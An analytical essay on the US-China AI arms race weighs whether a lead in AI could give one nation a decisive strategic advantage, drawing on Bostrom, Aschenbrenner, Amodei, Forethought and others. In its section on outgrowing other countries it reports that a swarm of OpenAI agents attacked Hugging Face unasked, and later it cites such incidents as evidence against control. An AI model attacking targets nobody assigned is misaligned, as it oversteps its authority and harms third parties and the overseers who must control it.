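# The AI Arms Race and Whether Any Nation Can Gain a Decisive Advantage from It

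## What the dispute is about

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in their economies and armed forces. American officials describe it as a contest with a winner. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with President Donald Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The law professors Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the plan's primary goal is "dominance in this global race". In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that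 way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

The dispute is about how much power a lead in AI would give a country. Few people doubt that a country can take the lead, at least for a while. If a lead would bring power over every rival, then falling behind is close to the worst thing that can happen to a great power, and nearly any sacrifice to stay ahead looks justified. If it would bring less than that, the racing countries may be taking on debt and danger for a decisive advantage that none of them can get. A decisive advantage may also be possible, but trying to gain it could start a war, bankrupt a government or tear a society apart before any country succeeded.

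### The technology

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them on compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, Adam Segal writes that many leaders of these companies expect "scaling laws" to keep holding. According to these laws, a model's performance rises at a predictable rate as its size, training data and computing power grow. Governments therefore count chips to judge who is ahead. Segal puts the American share of the world's chip-cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent, figures that are now more than a year old.

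Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Neither term has a clear threshold that an outside observer could see a country cross. Rendall and colleagues set the bar for AGI higher, at the level of the most competent humans, while a few writers say AGI is already here. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are similarly imprecise. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters have since shifted their estimates to within a decade.

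Recent US government usage has made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. In an order of 29 September 2026, the text of which appeared in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House has applied it to a web portal that answers questions about government services. Writers on the race use "superintelligence" to mean something far stronger that nobody has yet shown to exist.

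Much of the dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. This loop could involve software alone, or also chip design and the factories that make the chips. Researchers call a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much engineering at AI companies now relies on AI coding agents.

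An example with invented numbers shows how accelerating progress could widen a lead in a race. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year in two countries and one is six months ahead, the leader will stay about 1.4 times as capable as the other for as long as the trend lasts. If each gain instead shortens the time to the next doubling, the ratio grows. Once the leader has been doubling every month for six months, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. The example leaves out everything that might slow the leader or help the follower, and the serious disagreement is about those factors.

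### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, each side builds up largely because the other does. An essay by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis gives the standard example. The United States developed the atomic bomb in its wartime Manhattan Project and used it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union then built its own arsenal, and the nuclear standoff of the Cold War followed. Two countries that both invest heavily in AI because it makes their factories more productive are competing, but they are not in an arms race in this sense, because neither would slow down if the other did.

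States can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. AI can easily create this dilemma because a system that finds the holes in a country's own computer networks can also find the holes in a rival's, and the rival cannot easily tell from outside which use is intended. The rival also cannot count AI systems as it counts planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so it has to guess how far behind it is. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race itself helps to create one, because each government reads the other's investment as hostile and responds in kind, which then seems to confirm that the race was real.

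### A scale of advantage

"Ahead" covers positions that differ enormously in what they let a country do to others, and it helps to set them out in order.

The mildest advantage is a commercial lead, in which customers at home and abroad prefer a country's AI products. Chinese developers have one in part of the American market. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that firms across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The report's foreword compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and removing it cost taxpayers billions of dollars. This kind of dependence is expensive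 to undo and may enable espionage, but it does not let China dictate to the United States.

An AI lead could be valuable in a war without guaranteeing victory or preventing heavy losses. Mateusz imagines a United States that could count on eventually defeating all the BRICS countries together, a group that includes China, Russia and India, but would still suffer sizeable losses. In a milder case, with invented figures, an AI lead might raise a country's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. Military planners would welcome that improvement, but the country's leader would still face a 20% chance of defeat, and heavy losses even in victory.

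A country's bargaining position improves partly because its odds of winning improve, since rivals take a threat more seriously when the side making it would probably win. Bargaining power can also come from having something to share or withhold. Amodei has proposed that democracies offer the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. A government in that position gets better terms than it otherwise would, but it still has to negotiate. Better odds and a stronger bargaining position together can be called a partial advantage, a lead that helps a country against a major rival without letting it impose its will.

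Decisive strategic advantage is at the top of the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority great enough to achieve "complete world domination". A state would have it if, for example, it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces before any rival could fire, and then keep them from rebuilding. Such a state would have overcome its rivals' second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

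Whether an AI system gives a nation a decisive advantage depends on its rivals' capabilities, so it cannot be judged from the system's abilities alone. The EA Forum page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Similarly, an AI system that could overwhelm the defences of 2026 might fail against a rival that had since used somewhat weaker AI to strengthen its defences.

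Mateusz counts an advantage as the kind that advocates of the arms race want only if its holder could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm. Bostrom's definition has no such condition. Mateusz illustrates how demanding the condition is with North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have used stone-age weapons to drive off every attempt at contact. The example is weaker than it looks, because no modern state has badly wanted anything from the island. In a more important case, a country that could subdue China only by killing tens of millions of people might have a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition but not by Mateusz's, and an elected government could not easily use that advantage.

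### What speakers mean by winning

Few people who talk about winning say where they stand on this scale. The official summary of the *AI Action Plan* uses mostly commercial language, saying that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" gets to set global standards and gains broad economic and security benefits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in March 2026 that the nation leading in AI would be the leading military power, according to the National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer expects a country that falls behind in AI to fall behind in everything, including science and education.

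The writers who developed the idea also describe it differently. Amodei speaks of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term because both men want to know how the United States could use AI to make its values prevail. This seems unjustified for Amodei's phrase, at least, because a country can have robust military superiority over a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to give it orders. The difference is easy to miss in debate, where people often cite evidence of a commercial or military edge to support a conclusion about domination.

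It is also unclear who would hold the advantage, because a company's advantage in AI becomes a national one only if the government can direct it. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The firms understand their systems better than the officials who would have to use them, and the two sides do not always want the same things. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using the company's model in operations in Iran.

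### How the idea of a race took hold

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American politicians took it as a challenge. By 2020 a House Armed Services Committee report was urging the United States to win "the AI race". For some years it was unclear whether such phrases meant more than ordinary economic rivalry, and business leaders used them largely to argue against regulation. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things with regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry and let China or somebody else move faster.

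The larger claim, that the winner would shape the future of the world, became prominent in 2024. Mateusz mainly credits two essays published that year, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also covers the "AI tech stack."

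Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within days revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. His own order of 23 January aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The Action Plan followed on 23 July. "We believe we're in an AI race," said David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, in AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025). The plan's pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. They do not include a state-run crash programme of the kind the commission wanted, so the government adopted the language of a race but left most of the development to private firms. In September 2026 the administration agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence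 Dialogue" with Beijing, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### Three positions and the questions between them

Aschenbrenner and Amodei, building on a possibility Bostrom described, argue that the first country or coalition to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, so democracies should make sure they build it first. Arbel and Tokson argue that any lead will be partial and short-lived because knowledge leaks and rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is self-defeating because the country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or build something no government can control.

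These positions overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, grants the race advocates' premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and draws the opposite conclusion from it: a rival that believes the same thing has every reason to strike first. Mateusz shows why such combinations are possible by breaking the case for racing into four claims:

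- AI could in principle give one of today's superpowers a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the country that has it.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying for it remains the best policy even after rivals have reacted.

A reader can accept any of these and reject the one below it. Only the last amounts to a reason to race, and it depends on what other governments do as much as on what AI can do. The three camps therefore part on questions that evidence can at least narrow:

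1. Are the United States and China in an arms race at all? If China is mainly after useful applications, an American sprint for superintelligence could create the rival it was meant to beat.
2. How long does a lead in AI last? Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rival countries and through a country's own economy and armed forces, shortens it. So does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and cheaply copies part of its ability. Scarce compute and recursive self-improvement might lengthen it.
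3. Could an AI lead overcome a rival with second-strike capability? If it could not, a decisive advantage over China or Russia is out of reach however good the models become.
4. What did earlier technological leads do for the countries that held them?
5. Does racing make war more likely, and in particular preventive war, which a state begins in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger later?
6. Could the race bankrupt a state? Private investors carry most of the cost at present, which leaves open who would bear the losses if the returns failed to come.
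7. Could it fracture the societies that run it? In a Quinnipiac University poll that the Hindustan Times cites, 73 percent of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

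## The case that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage

Every step in this argument depends on the one before it. AI systems take over AI research. Research then speeds up, so a country with a lead of a few months soon has technology years ahead of its rivals'. With that technology it builds weapons they cannot match, breaks into their computer networks and grows its economy faster than theirs, until they can no longer refuse its demands.

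Bostrom tied decisive advantage to the speed of the "take-off", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, explains that a hard, or fast, take-off would bring such an advantage in a very short time. How fast it must be depends on the gap between competitors. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week take-off before the runner-up started, but the two would go through a ten-year take-off almost side by side. Bostrom wrote mainly about rival AI projects, while Aschenbrenner and Amodei apply similar reasoning to countries.

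### How research could speed itself up

A company that has trained one AI capable of doing AI research can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Amodei (2025), writing in the Wall Street Journal, called the result a "country of geniuses contained in a data center" and thought AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering by 2027. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. AI research is suited to automation because much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, and because it produces better AI researchers.

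According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, more compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, which then get more out of the compute. But the returns diminish. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide among many workers. That speed-up is close to the square root of the compute advantage. If the same relationship held more widely, a tenfold speed-up from extra compute alone would take about a hundred times as much compute. The strong version of the case therefore requires the AIs doing the research to become better as well as more numerous.

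Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process has begun and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. He runs one of the companies involved, so he sees things that outsiders cannot, but his essay does not show a speed-up anywhere near tenfold.

### Turning a lead in time into a lead in technology

Suppose automated research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, and the leading country automates its research four months before its rival. By the time the rival automates, the leader's advantage will have grown from four months of ordinary progress to 40.

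After the rival also automates, the gap between it and the leader depends on whether research keeps getting faster. The table uses invented speeds and assumes that the rival repeats the leader's path exactly, four months later. Each entry gives the gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Months since the leader automated | Speed stays at 10× | Speed doubles every four months (10×, 20×, 40×) | Speed halves every four months (10×, 5×, 2.5×) |
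|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 12 | 40 | 160 | 10 |

The follower is always four months behind the leader, but the technological gap between them is the progress the leader made in its last four months. That gap widens while research accelerates and shrinks when research slows, even if the follower makes no special effort to catch up.

A simple growth equation shows when a country's lead in AI would widen. Let *A* be the capability of a country's AI, and suppose that a month of research increases it by an amount proportional to *A* raised to the power *p*. If *p* is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially and the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, as in the column where speed is constant. If *p* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the capability that the next month of research adds, and the ratio grows. If *p* is below 1, the ratio falls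 towards 1 and the lead gradually stops mattering. Better AI raises *p*, while increasingly difficult discoveries and shortages of chips for experiments lower it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, includes a possible future in which such bottlenecks "bite hard" and competitors soon catch up.

The table also assumes that the follower has to do its own research, which Aschenbrenner thinks is false at present. He warns that China could steal the algorithms or the model itself, and that it could use a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion immediately. A theft in month four would eliminate the entire 40-month gap. If China then took fewer precautions than the United States, it might even pull ahead.

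### How large a lead would have to be

Aschenbrenner measures a decisive lead by the 1991 Gulf War, which he treats as a contest between armies 20 to 30 years apart in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. By his figures, the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding.

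Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least tenfold. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years becomes 20 or 30 years of technology, enough to match the gap in the Gulf War, but a four-month lead becomes only three years and four months. To turn four months into 20 to 30 years, research would have to run at 60 to 90 times the ordinary pace. The accelerating column of the table would reach that range in month 16, with research at 80 times the ordinary pace and a gap of almost 27 years. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The arithmetic is consistent with that, but a tenfold speed-up alone would not make a few months' lead decisive on the scale of the Gulf War.

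The comparison is also weak because the coalition fought with equipment it had already built and trained with. A country with 27 years' worth of new designs but no time to manufacture them would be in a different position. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robots, so the leader would also have more weapons than its rivals, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He finds economic growth in the tens of percent a year plausible.

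Cyber operations need much less manufacturing, which makes them the most likely early use of a lead. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new capability for finding software vulnerabilities into use within weeks. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and chain together such vulnerabilities without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A country that had such a model first could repair its own systems while its rivals' systems stayed open to attack. It is much less clear whether the country could keep them open long enough to disable an army.

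*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over China, Russia or the United States. Subnuclear dominance might be decisive against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents too, and his conclusion about complete dominance depends on this.

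### Decisive advantage without a sudden jump

Many people who doubt the case for a decisive advantage doubt that there will be a hard take-off. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a slow take-off was more likely to leave power spread among many actors. They reasoned that commercial developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to bring out alternatives.

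Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project might dominate even if take-off is gradual. For the sake of argument, he accepts AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of under four months when it is 100 times faster. He puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

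In Kokotajlo's model, a project could build up this lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published innovations as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations has the most to work with. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still made its first bomb four years after the United States.

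Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He had treated a lead in secret innovations as a lead in time. Suppose everyone makes ten innovations a month and the leader has 360 secret ones, so a rival needs 36 months to match them. If public research speeds everyone up to 100 innovations a month, the rival can match them in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,600 secret innovations. It might manage that if its own secret work caused most of the acceleration, but probably not if most of the new ideas came from research open to everyone. The calculation that turned four months into 40 also depends on secrecy, because it assumes that the leader's automated research gives the follower no help.

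### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming so much richer than the rest of the world that others could not compete. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this route and describes its conclusions as tentative. With AGI and robots, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so its economic growth might keep speeding up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

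The essay describes each country's output with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. If *k* is 0.01, economies of size 2 and size 1 start out growing at 2 percent and 1 percent a year. The larger one is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and about 51 times after 49. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit sets in.

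Trade complicates this, because the United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded with one another. A country or trading bloc has to begin with more than half. Forethought thinks an AI lead might raise the United States above half without its allies, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, so the calculation presumably raises the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

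No country makes everything it needs. If the United States abruptly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover, for instance, what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Forethought considers that loss bearable, because an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon make up for it.

Forethought is more worried about the technology spreading to other countries. American AI systems would be most profitable when they directed workers and machines all over the world, for example by showing a German factory how to build advanced robots. Germany would then have the robots and know how to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies some of their most lucrative sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop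 its technology from spreading. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets and AIs would be easy to stop from leaking them. A July 2026 incident casts doubt on how easily AIs can be controlled. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

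Even a temporary economic lead might become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so other countries would find it hard to catch up with one that captured most of the rest. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, especially if its rivals anticipated the attempt.

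### What the authors want governments to do

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to secure its AI labs against theft and lead an alliance of democracies with a comfortable margin over China. He thinks an arms-control treaty would be too unstable, because either side could break it and race ahead to superintelligence. A lead of two years, rather than two months, would also make the United States safer, he argues, because it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it controlled its systems. Afterwards, it would use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as it built the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

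In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a similar coalition of democracies, which would secure its own supply of chips and keep advanced ones from its adversaries. By September 2026 he was more worried about speed. He now wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He still would not let China get ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones, and reports that he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their current lead. He also wants limits on chip sales to China and protection against model theft and distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

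Slowing down while staying ahead is difficult because every month of caution uses up some of the lead. Two analyses suggest that a slowdown may reduce the lead less than it seems. Parrack argues that the main American asset is a ninefold advantage in compute, which would survive a slowdown in research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese labs progress partly by following American ones, so they would slow down too if they had less to follow.

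Anthropic's policy paper recommends tighter export controls and argues that these, combined with action against distillation, could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from such controls, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss its argument. It also claims less than Aschenbrenner does. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. A lead in such a contest could be very valuable but still only partial.

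Other writers accept that superintelligence could be decisive but do not want any country to race for it. In his book, Bostrom argued for collaboration and for developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Kokotajlo hoped that a project with a decisive advantage would decline to take over the world, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for a strategic monopoly. They advise states to deter such bids, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete through ordinary economic and military strength. Forethought's essay on growth makes no recommendation, although it considers an American-led bloc with extended chip controls the most likely to seek a decisive advantage.

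### What has to be true

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list what an American national project would have to achieve, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and converting better AI into a decisive advantage. They think some of these tasks look so difficult that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous. Bauschard complains that people who talk about leading in AI rarely specify which capabilities the leader has, by how much and for how long. A more specific version of the case can answer that complaint. A partial advantage would require much less, but gaining a decisive advantage over a major power by military means requires all of the following.

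1. AI can do most of AI research, including deciding what to try, and this makes the whole process many times faster. If AI wrote nearly all the code at the leading labs and their models still improved at the old rate, this premise would be in trouble.
2. The acceleration continues long enough to turn a lead of months into one of decades. Each round of automation should then bring a larger gain than the last.
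3. Rivals cannot copy progress as fast as the leader makes it. The delay between a new ability appearing in American models and in Chinese ones measures this directly, and it should grow as AI does more of the research.
4. The leader can turn designs into working weapons, in quantity, before its lead runs out. The relevant number is the time from a finished design to trained units in the field, which depends on minerals, factories and logistics as much as on software.
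5. Those weapons can prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If even a few missiles would probably get through to the leader's cities, the advantage is partial.
6. Rivals fail to stop the leader in time, whether by sabotage, embargo or war. How well they can see each other's progress, and how easily they can damage each other's data centres, bears on this.
7. The leading government controls both the AI and the companies that built it, and is willing to use the advantage. Every incident in which AI agents attack targets that nobody assigned to them counts against the first part of this premise.

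## The case that any lead will be partial and short-lived

The case for a decisive advantage fails if any of its conditions fails, so critics can reject it without doubting that AI will become very capable. Many of them expect that it will, and some take superintelligence seriously. But they doubt that one country could stay far enough ahead for long enough, or do enough with its lead, to dominate a rival the size of China.

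### Possible in theory, out of reach in practice

Mateusz thinks that advocates of racing defend only the last of his four claims, that racing is the best policy even after rivals react, and take the other three for granted. The first, that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, would be true even if building such an AI took a century. The third is about the United States with its present technology, politics and rivals, over a period short enough to justify the investment.

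Mateusz doubts the third claim mainly because the longer the project takes, the more likely chance events are to determine who finishes first. Advocates answer that recursive self-improvement would shorten the wait, but he replies that nobody knows what would set it off or where it would stop. He suspects that people go from "we know very little, so much may be possible" to "everything we want is achievable soon". His argument leaves the third claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false. He was also writing in spring 2025, well before Amodei announced that self-improvement had begun.

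The fourth claim can be false even if the third is true, because China might sabotage the American project, start its own, or attack. The United States could also finish the race stronger than China and still be worse off than if it had never raced.

Even a small chance of gaining a decisive advantage can justify racing if the advantage is valuable enough, so Mateusz is too quick to conclude that anyone who finds it plausible that decisive AI is out of reach should probably reject racing. Suppose, with invented scores, that a decisive advantage scores 100, a failed race scores minus 30, and not racing scores zero. Racing is then the better choice if the chance of success is above 23 percent. If not racing scores minus 10, because China might gain the advantage first, the threshold falls to about 15 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on how bad a failed race would be.

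### The North Sentinel comparison

Mateusz uses North Sentinel, an Indian island with perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants, as an example of the limits of superior power. He slightly overstates the case when he writes that all attempts at contact have met with violence and failed. Visits by the Indian anthropologist Triloknath Pandit, which began in 1967, led to a friendly meeting in January 1991, and another peaceful contact followed that year. Still, the islanders continued to live apart, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. Mateusz concedes in a footnote that the outsiders' methods may be mostly to blame for the failures.

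India could take the island by force, but it protects the islanders' isolation by law. The example shows that a state may decline to use overwhelming power when using it would bring little gain and do serious moral harm. A government that believed its survival was at stake might be less restrained.

China also differs from the islanders in ways that make the comparison less useful. Nobody outside the island has described the Sentinelese language, so an outsider could hardly deliver an ultimatum or negotiate a surrender. China's government can understand a threat and sign an agreement, and it has cities and industries it does not want to lose. In that respect China would be easier to coerce, although it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mateusz himself warns against assuming that power over others grows in proportion to technology, and he refers readers to Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew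 empires with a much smaller technological lead.

### If decisive AI is out of reach

Mateusz then supposes that the United States races for decisive AI without knowing that it is unattainable. The outcome depends on whether the country gains even a partial advantage.

AI research may reach a plateau before any nation gains a decisive advantage. Progress could prove harder than expected, or companies could find limited, tool-like systems more profitable. Investors might then abandon even promising lines of research, though the useful products already invented would remain.

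The more dangerous possibility is an armed stand-off, in which both countries keep improving their military AI at about the same rate and neither dares to strike first. Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with displays of force and proxy wars that could escalate into a direct war. He particularly worries that a government might put an unreliable AI system in charge of nuclear weapons, although the United States and China have agreed not to. He also concedes that autonomous weapons could make a war less deadly by replacing soldiers and hitting targets more precisely.

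If the United States gains a partial advantage, it will have to decide how to use it before China catches up. It could attack, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when they were building up nuclear forces. These are only two cases, and an American president might choose differently if China could not retaliate, but with only a partial American advantage, China still could.

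A cyberattack on China's AI programme would be less drastic. Mateusz compares it with Stuxnet, a computer worm that took years to prepare and damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Much of that preparation was "upcode engineering", gathering intelligence about the target and arranging the conditions for the attack. He thinks this is harder to automate than writing the malicious code, because AI has less data to learn from. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since become very good at finding software flaws, but a flaw is useful only to an attacker who knows which systems matter and can reach them. China also has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran had, and would expect an attack.

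Even if the United States is unwilling to attack, a partial advantage could discourage China from starting a war or win better terms in a negotiation, so Mateusz goes too far in saying that seeking an advantage would be pointless. But these are ordinary benefits of being stronger, and they would justify much smaller risks than the chance to decide the world's future would.

### What to do with a year's lead

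In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. In this scenario, China's leaders see that AGI is possible, declare an emergency and start a crash programme, which can borrow or steal much of the method. Gwern lists four options for the United States in the meantime.

Massive hacking could disrupt China's AI projects without starting a nuclear war, but it would have to continue indefinitely. If each successful attack set China back by three months, the United States would need a new one every three months to keep China from advancing, while China rebuilt its systems to keep the attackers out.

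The United States could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. China would veto the strikes in the Security Council, and carrying them out anyway would mean attacking a nuclear power.

Sharing or licensing the technology is more realistic, and it resembles Amodei's plan to offer the benefits of AI in exchange for support. But if China expects to have its own AGI in a year, a deal only gives it access a year sooner, and it will not offer much more than that is worth. The United States might get useful concessions on safety or trade, but it would not get China's submission.

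Finally, it could do nothing and enjoy a year of growth at 10 percent or more. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent, it would end the year about 8 percent richer than it would have been, a large gain but not enough to dominate China.

Gwern also anticipates the reply that the AGIs will think of something. They might, but asking an AI does not help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. Gwern's example is the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, which could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy but "was never going to happen".

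Gwern's challenge is strongest if AGI is fairly stable and a rival is one year behind. Aschenbrenner instead thinks a year of automated research could take the leader from AGI to superintelligence, which might create options that do not exist today. But a government relying on such options would be starting the race without knowing what it would do if it won.

### A contest with no finish line

The *AI Action Plan* compares the AI race with the space race, which had an obvious end when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such moment. If one country develops a powerful system, the other keeps working and eventually has one too. A country could win for good only by using its temporary advantage to disable its competitor permanently. They see three ways to do that:

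- It could conquer the other country.
- It could destroy the other country's ability to do AI research, which would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring.
- It could threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent subordination.

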